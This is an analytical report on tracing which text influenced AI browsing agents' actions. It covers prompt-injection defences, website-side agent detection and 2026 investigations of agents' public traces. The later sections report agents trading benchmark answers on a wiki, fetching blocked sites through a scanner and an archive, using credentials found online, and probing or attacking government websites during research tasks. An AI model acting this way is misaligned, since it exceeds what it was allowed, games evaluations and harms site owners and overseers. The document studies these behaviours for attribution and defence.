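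The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes between an agent using a text, deriving new content from it, and making a decision that depended on it. A single label can blur these three relations. An ordinary log can record that the agent used the text. But saying that a decision depended on the text is a claim about what would have happened without it, and according to the survey, a record can't support such a claim without a replay like those in the previous section.

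SPIDES covers influence as well as copying, because its context label applies to everything the agent does after reading a text. If the labels were correct and the context was still trusted when the agent acted, a stranger's text can't have caused the action. An untrusted context shows only that the text could have caused it, so labels are better evidence that planted text didn't cause an action than that it did.

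They are even weaker evidence of authority. A user may want the agent to follow text that is labelled untrusted, as with the printer's setup page. A shop could also write "add the extended warranty" on its own page, and an agent might add it even though the user never wanted one. SPIDES would allow that action because the operator vouches for the text. The label "trusted" means that somebody vouches for the content, whether or not the user wants the agent to follow it.

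The strength of the evidence also depends on who assigned the label:

- INTACT gets its labels by observing the page's scripts, but a hostile page could interfere with its recorder, as with LiteAgent's. Iqbal suggests building the recorder into the browser instead.
- SPIDES relies on site operators. If the shop forgot to label a review, SPIDES would treat it as trusted, and the record would wrongly rule the review out as a cause. Iqbal cites a test of another defence based on labels, in which one mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks from 0% to 6%.
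- SOPGuard relies on the model's own account of which texts it used. The survey's authors consider an agent's reports about itself the weakest kind of record.

An attacker could exploit SOPGuard's method by planting text that causes the model to wrongly identify the current page as its only source. SOPGuard's developers tried this on a sample of 100 cases, and leaks increased only slightly, even when they optimised the text over many attempts. They accept that a better attack may exist.

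Operators may not do the labelling, and CELLMATE's sitemaps have the same problem. Zverev and colleagues reply that labelling is similar to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. That comparison seems reasonable for a fixed area such as a review section, but less so for pages whose content and layout change often.

### Labels that spread to everything

Once an agent has read one untrusted review, SPIDES labels every later tool call untrusted. This is hard for an attacker to evade, but it gives R5, which served the user's request, the same label as R6, which didn't.

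SOPGuard's developers rejected a similar rule for their own system. If every text had the labels of all the sites visited so far, an agent that had once opened the user's bank page would trigger a warning whenever it filled in a form elsewhere. This is why they ask the model which texts it used. To measure how well it answers, they compare the correct set of origins, *O*, with the predicted set, *O*′:

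accuracy = |*O* ∩ *O*′| / |*O* ∪ *O*′|.

If an agent has visited ten sites but used text from only one, labelling the agent's text with all ten sites gives a score of 0.1. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, SOPGuard's average score was at least 0.955 for two to ten sites. It was less accurate with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

Labelling too little can let a leak through, while labelling too much causes needless warnings. Wang and colleagues point out that some mistakes do no harm. If a text came from sites A and B but SOPGuard lists only B, it still warns when the agent writes the text on site C. That is enough for a security tool, but an investigator relying on the same record would not learn that A was involved.

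SPIDES hides text to try to delay the spread, but this works only until the agent needs to read that text. In 15 of the 56 test tasks, the right action depended on untrusted or private information. Agents revealed hidden text an average of 1.10 to 2.73 times per task, depending on the model. Summarizing reviews is easier because the second model can write the summary.

INTACT mostly avoids the problem by using very little text for each decision. As a result, its planner can't compare values in different elements, such as the prices of two kettles.

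### The cost of asking the user

All three systems ask the user when their rules can't settle a case. Iqbal argues that asking about every step would defeat the purpose of an agent. INTACT asks only about third-party elements, so it would not have interrupted the user in 979 of 1,091 ordinary tasks. Many of the interruptions in the other 112 would have had little value, because in 58 of those tasks the third party ran a cookie or privacy dialog, and in 22 the supposed third party was the site's own domain.

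SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Zverev and colleagues argue that SOPGuard needs fewer because it protects against less. When they added enough approval requests to give every defence the same guarantees, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with few approvals. They also think SPIDES could need fewer approvals if it could track when the user was logged in to a site, but doing this reliably is difficult.

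A system that asks fewer questions overall can still ask some that aren't useful. In one harmless task, an agent had to check a discount on a deals website against the price listed by a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total, because the product's name had to move from one site to the other. SPIDES didn't ask for approval in 21 of the runs.

SOPGuard's developers argue that approval turns an automatic transfer into one the user has chosen, much like copying and pasting. But as with OpenAI's link warnings, approval doesn't prove that the user understood what they were approving. SPIDES had zero successful attacks on the assumption that the user always recognises a dangerous request. In Anthropic's experiment, however, most testers approved a dangerous request.

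The wording of SOPGuard's warning also matters, because it names only the two sites between which the data would move. If SOPGuard did check R6, the user would learn that information from shop.example was about to go to helper.example, but not that a stranger's review had suggested sending it.

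## What can websites and outside investigators establish?

Most of the methods described so far use records from the agent's side, such as its tool calls or the text it read. A website can log the requests it receives and use its own scripts to record what a visitor does on its pages, but it has neither the agent's records nor the user's prompt. In the kettle example, the operator of helper.example would have records of R6 (the agent's visit, with an order number in the address) and R7 (the logo), but not of the stranger's review on shop.example.

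A website's operator might want to know whether software made a visit, which product it was, and whose instruction it followed. The operator can have good evidence on the first two questions but hardly any on the third.

### Declared names and signed requests

Every browser sends a User-Agent header that describes the software. Some AI companies put a product name there, such as ClaudeBot or Perplexity-User. But a program can put anything in this header, and many browsing agents use an ordinary Chromium browser and send its usual header. *FP-Agent*, a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that agents running on a user's own computer also share the user's home IP address.

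A newer mechanism, Web Bot Auth, makes a name harder to fake:

1. The agent's operator keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a fixed web address.
2. The agent's software signs part of a request with the private key.
3. The website, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in a directory of bots, gives the address of OpenAI's keys. Its "Access" field lists ChatGPT agent as "intermediary", the value for bots that end users can control, rather than "direct", the value for bots that their operator controls. A website can therefore learn that a user may have directed the visit. But the entry describes the product as a whole, so a website can't use it to distinguish R1, which the user asked for, from R6, which the user didn't.

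A signature also doesn't show that a language model took part. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script could use an authenticated agent identity. Nor is a missing signature evidence of a human visitor, because signing is voluntary. *FP-Agent* lists Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that didn't participate, and participating agents can choose which requests to sign.

A signature also doesn't distinguish action-triggered requests from automatic ones. If the agent's browser signs everything it sends, helper.example will receive a valid signature with the logo request as well as the visit.

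A website's operator can identify an agent correctly and still misread the requests that follow. In August 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT agent to open a test address on his site and found that its headers identified it. A Cloudflare feature then caused crawlers from the search engines Bing and Yandex to visit the address, but Willison mistakenly concluded that the agent was leaking it to them.

### Behavioural fingerprints

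Websites can also try to recognise agents by how they type, scroll and move the pointer. Researchers call such a pattern a behavioural fingerprint. It doesn't appear in the request headers or in a click's isTrusted value, so a website has to record it with a script in its pages.

*FP-Agent* used a test site that gave each visitor a separate copy at a random address, so the researchers knew who made each visit. Seven agents, including ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome and Comet, each ran 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks in 546 sessions.

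The agents' pointers jumped straight to each click, while people's pointers moved continuously. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, and Browser Use typed with about five milliseconds between keys. The table gives F1 scores for a classifier that used such differences to identify the agent or recognise a human. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

| Features | F1, tasks seen in training | F1, a new task |
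|---|---|---|
| Browser characteristics, such as fonts and screen size | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores apply to tasks the classifier had already seen. When it used only behaviour, its score fell sharply on a new task, and real websites offer far more than three tasks. The classifier also had to choose among the seven agents and "human", so it would mislabel an eighth agent.

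The researchers then tried Cloudflare's free bot controls on the same site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User while Claude and Comet were working, but the IP addresses showed that these requests came from the providers' servers, not the local browsers. One agent session can reach a website from two places, so an operator who blocks one may wrongly believe they have blocked the agent.

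*Proof-of-Agentness* tested a harder distinction, between agents and simpler automated programs ("bots"). Twelve people, six bot configurations and three agent configurations made 720 visits to a test shop. The researchers trained four classifiers on two of the three shopping tasks and tested them on the third, repeating this until each task had been the test task. They also kept four of the twelve people out of the training data.

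| Classifier | Correct, of 600 test visits | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 600 | None |
| XGBoost | 593 | 7 agent visits labelled as bots |
| Support vector machine | 554 | 46 bot visits labelled as agents |
| Logistic regression | 553 | 47 bot visits labelled as agents |

No classifier mislabelled a human visit as automated, but only 24 of the 600 visits were human, all from the same four people. Even if those 24 visits had been independent, a classifier that mislabels 10% of human visits would have had about an 8% chance of getting them all right. On a site with 10,000 human visits and 500 agent visits, that error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms, twice the number of agent visits.

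*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines behaviour with the timing of requests, how each client sets up an encrypted connection, and its headers. It reports 100% accuracy in distinguishing six agent systems, people and traditional crawlers on the researchers' own test site. One clue was that Browser Use sent combinations of Fetch Metadata headers that break the browser rules. After three requests, the F1 score was only just above 0.6, so a website that wants to stop an agent early has much weaker evidence than one that waits for more requests.

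The next table compares what a website can learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Did software make the visit? | Which product was it? | Whose instruction did it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the User-Agent header | A claim | A claim | No evidence |
| Valid signature | Strong evidence | Strong evidence of who holds the key | No evidence |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Strong evidence in tests | Good evidence, for products in the training data | No evidence |

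An agent's software clicks and types the same way whichever instruction the model is following, so a fingerprint is unlikely to change when the agent obeys planted text. In the kettle example, the other evidence about the instruction is split between two sites. The shop has the stranger's review, and the operator of helper.example receives R6. Because the agent opened the helper.example address directly, no referrer connects the two.

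### What counts as a request

Figures about agent traffic depend heavily on which requests the researchers count. *Proof-of-Agentness* reports a median of 10.5 requests per agent visit and 14 per human visit, counting pages and data requests but not images, style sheets, other static files or telemetry. These exclusions explain why both figures are far below HTTP Archive's median of 77 requests for a single desktop page.

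The same choice affects timing. The median gap of about 3.2 seconds between an agent's requests, which seemed to distinguish agents from people, applies only to the filtered list. If images and scripts were included, most gaps would probably be a fraction of a second for both agents and people.

A website's own measurements can add requests too. If a script reports every pointer movement to the server as it happens, it fills the log with automatic requests. Kang and colleagues avoided most of these requests by keeping events in the browser's memory and sending them when the visitor left the page or hid the tab, or when more than 5,000 events had built up.

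Estimates of total AI traffic have a similar problem. *FP-Agent* first cites a Cloudflare figure of 38.7% for 2024 as the share of the top million websites that AI bots visited, and later as the share of web traffic that came from AI bots. The first version is more plausible, since the paper also says that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of HTML traffic in 2025.

That 8.7% covers only requests for HTML. Suppose AI bots fetch nothing else, while every other visitor loads pages of 71 files, three of them HTML, which are HTTP Archive's medians for inner pages. Of every 1,000 HTML requests, 87 would come from AI bots and 913 from other visitors. Those 913 would belong to about 304 page loads, with roughly 21,600 requests in total, so AI bots would make only about 0.4% of all requests. Browsing agents also load images and scripts, so this figure would be closer to 8.7% if more of the bots were browsing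 agents.

### Public traces of agents in 2026

Outside investigators have even less evidence than websites, because they usually can't see any site's log. In 2026, some of them found other evidence in the public records of web services that agents had used during their tasks.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes one such search. Reuters had reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, an independent researcher had his own AI agent search elsewhere on the web for the odd names those agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Names and phrases are useful leads, but anyone can copy them once they are published.

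Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, took a more systematic approach. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a security service that scans web addresses for anyone who submits them. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), they added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request.

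Agents appear to have used the scanner and the archive to fetch pages for them. An agent submitted an address, the service fetched it, and the agent read the result. This let agents reach sites that their own restrictions blocked. The target website would normally receive the request from the scanner or the archive, much as a link preview request comes from the messaging company. The service's public record includes the address and the time, but not the agent's prompt or reasoning.

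### Submitted addresses and page loads

This report treats a service's request for an address as action-triggered when an agent submitted that address. If the service opens the address in a browser, loading the page may trigger many automatic requests. An investigator who counts both kinds together will overstate what the agents did.

Cable and colleagues count about 30,000 scans on urlquery.net that may have come from agents between November 2025 and September 2026. Each scan presumably corresponds to one submitted address. For the US Department of Education, they instead report more than 200,000 requests on 17 June 2026, but they do not explain how they separated submitted addresses from requests that followed as a page loaded.

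The addresses provide some evidence. The published examples belong to the site's data interface, which returns figures rather than a full page, so little else would load afterwards. But the site's own pages probably send similar requests when a visitor chooses a state and a year, so an address of this type doesn't prove that an agent submitted it. Some details do point to an agent submitting the address, because the site's code is unlikely to produce them. These include identification numbers tried in order, impossible state numbers and, in more than 10,000 requests, an extra tag beginning with "oai".

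In one published example, the digits after "oai" look like a timestamp. Read as seconds since the start of 1970, they give 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June 2026, 17 seconds before the archive saved the response. A program that added the current time to each address would produce such a tag, perhaps to make the archive fetch a new copy every time. This is good evidence that something outside the site composed the address, but only about 5% of all requests are tagged.

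The two kinds of request are even harder to separate when the submitted address contains a program. Cable and colleagues describe an agent that was apparently looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March 2026. After a direct request and a service that extracts text from web pages both failed, the agent wrote a small program, put it inside a web address and submitted it. If the scanner's browser ran the program, the resulting requests would count as automatic, like those of any other script on a page, even though the agent had written the program. The same technique appears in thousands of requests from mid-April, so an investigator who kept only the submitted addresses could miss a large part of the activity.

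### How the researchers inferred the task

The Department of Education requests provide the best evidence about the task. One question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web-research questions from Google, asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment in 2017–2018. Cable and colleagues matched the parameters in the requests to that school year, the measure of race-based bullying and the same four states. Of the requests with an "oai" tag, 99.6% used a combination of these parameters.

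An unrelated visitor would be very unlikely to request this combination thousands of times, so the match is strong evidence of what the tagged requests were for. It is also some evidence that the agents' instructions didn't involve computer security, since the question is about school statistics. But the researchers couldn't see the full prompt, which might have included other instructions.

Knowing the task doesn't identify the operator, because anyone can run an agent on a public set of questions. In an October 2026 example from Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, the lab's list of such cases, someone, or some system, used public web services to analyse a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner. Investigators matched the work to a question in Humanity's Last Exam, another public test. They found two workflows, one of which had its code spread across 42 addresses. The entry still lists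 the model and operator as unknown.

### How the researchers inferred the operator

Cable and colleagues connect the activity in two of the urlquery.net cases with the agents that had used the wiki. The targets, tactics and timing matched, and the use of programs in addresses collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. The public traces could connect one group of requests with another, but identifying the agents as OpenAI's depended on the company's earlier confirmation that the wiki agents were its own.

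The table lists the cases in which agents went beyond ordinary requests and tried to find security weaknesses. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* supplies some of the details for the first, second and fourth rows.

| Target and date (2026) | Apparent task | Intrusive activity | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico library, 25–26 May | Obtain a photograph | Seven probes | No direct link |
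| Data USA, 28 May | Find education data | Twelve requests | Linked to the wiki agents |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | Answer the question about counsellors | A simple probe that failed | Agents appeared to come from OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | Find data on medicines | A small number of probes and use of a pre-release server | Linked to the wiki agents |
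| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Find divorce records from 1905–1911 | 13 of 899 requests | Not confidently attributed |

In the Canadian case, the agents used the same archive and similar tactics at about the same time, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. That seems right, because similar tactics are weak evidence of who ran an agent if models from several developers use them. According to Transluce, models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok also tried to get around a US government website's registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs, though nobody has established that they succeeded.

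The researchers are also less confident about their oldest evidence. In November 2025, somebody used urlquery.net in bursts to look for historical theme-park statistics and Thai government data. The later agents used the same sources, but the early attempts were simpler and might have had a different origin.

These conclusions all depend on what the services made public. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the intrusion attempts on urlquery.net succeeded, but they couldn't see private scans or requests the agents sent by other routes. Another Australian case shows why these limits matter. According to Mint, the Australian government says an OpenAI model working on public medical research reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics service on 18 June. The files contained no individual medical information. OpenAI told the responsible agency about it on 10 September.

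### OpenAI's disclosures about US agencies

OpenAI has records that outsiders lack, which may include prompts, tool calls and the models' reasoning. On 25 September 2026 it disclosed some results of a review of its agents' internet use during training and evaluation. Transluce had also found traces of the activity and alerted the company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The table compares the three federal cases.

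| Agency | What the agents did | OpenAI's position | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Read public information on two websites | Confirmed, with no sign of account access, non-public data or changes | Transluce found agents probing SEC sites |
| Census Bureau | Got public data with developer credentials found online | Confirmed | Transluce reported activity aimed at its parent department, Commerce |
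| Department of Education | Tried a simple attack that failed | Still investigating | Transluce found the attempt, and the department found no effect on its systems |

The detail about the credentials comes from Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. The Census Bureau's log would presumably contain a valid credential belonging to another developer, so an investigator with only that log might attribute the requests to that developer. Discovering that an agent had found the credential online would require internal records of the agent's earlier steps.

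OpenAI's statement about the SEC is more detailed than anything an outsider could have produced. For example, it rules out the use of SEC credentials, which an outsider could hardly do from public traces. But OpenAI is the company responsible, and outsiders can't check its statement against the same records.

The Education Department's reviews showed no impact on its website or databases, so the attempt probably failed, but this doesn't show who sent the requests. In late September, Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating what it called an alleged incident.

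### Actions that nobody instructed

The government cases suggest that an agent given an ordinary research task can run into an obstacle and choose a method that neither its principal nor text planted in a page told it to use. Earlier sections considered only actions that followed instructions from one of those two sources.

According to CBS News, OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research tasks in which agents read public web content to answer questions. The order of events in the public records fits this explanation. In the Thai case, the agent tried simple methods first and moved to more elaborate ones as each failed. In New Mexico, the probes came after ordinary requests had failed.

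Planted instructions are a less likely explanation. The targets included a university library, a health institute and a national archive, and in each case an attacker would have had to place similar text where agents would read it. Investigators can't rule out planted instructions, because they don't have the pages as the agents received them.

Messages from other agents are harder to dismiss. If one agent posted a method on the wiki and another read and used it, the second agent was acting on untrusted content, even though no outside attacker wrote it. The wiki is known mainly for agents trading answers, and the public evidence doesn't show how often they learned methods there.

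It is also hard to be sure that the principal gave no such instruction. During training and evaluation the principal was OpenAI, which describes the behaviour as unexpected, but training may still have encouraged it. If a model is rewarded for finding the right answer and not penalised for how it does so, intrusive methods can become more common without anyone requesting them. Cable and colleagues say their timeline is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over several training runs but doesn't prove it.

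The tests that compare the user's request with a page's text would probably misclassify such an action. Suppose the shop stops showing reviews after the tenth page, and the agent tries to break into the review database to finish its summary. AttriGuard weakens any instructions in the pages and reruns the agent's decision. The agent might well make the same attempt, because the user's task and the missing reviews are still there, and AttriGuard would then count it as supported by the user's intent. CausalArmor might find that removing the user's request lowered the chance of the attempt much more than removing the page did, in which case it would raise no alarm.

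Both results would be accurate measurements of influence, since the agent wouldn't have attacked the database without the user's request. But the user asked for a summary and never authorised a break-in. A principal's words, like a stranger's, can therefore influence an action without authorising it.

An investigator with access to the model could test this third possibility by rerunning the agent with and without the obstacle. If the agent attacks the database in most runs where the shop withholds the reviews, but in none where it supplies them, the obstacle probably triggered the attacks. The investigator should also remove any planted text and messages from other agents, and check whether the full prompt permits such methods. If the attacks continue without planted text, outside messages or permission, the choice of method came from the model.
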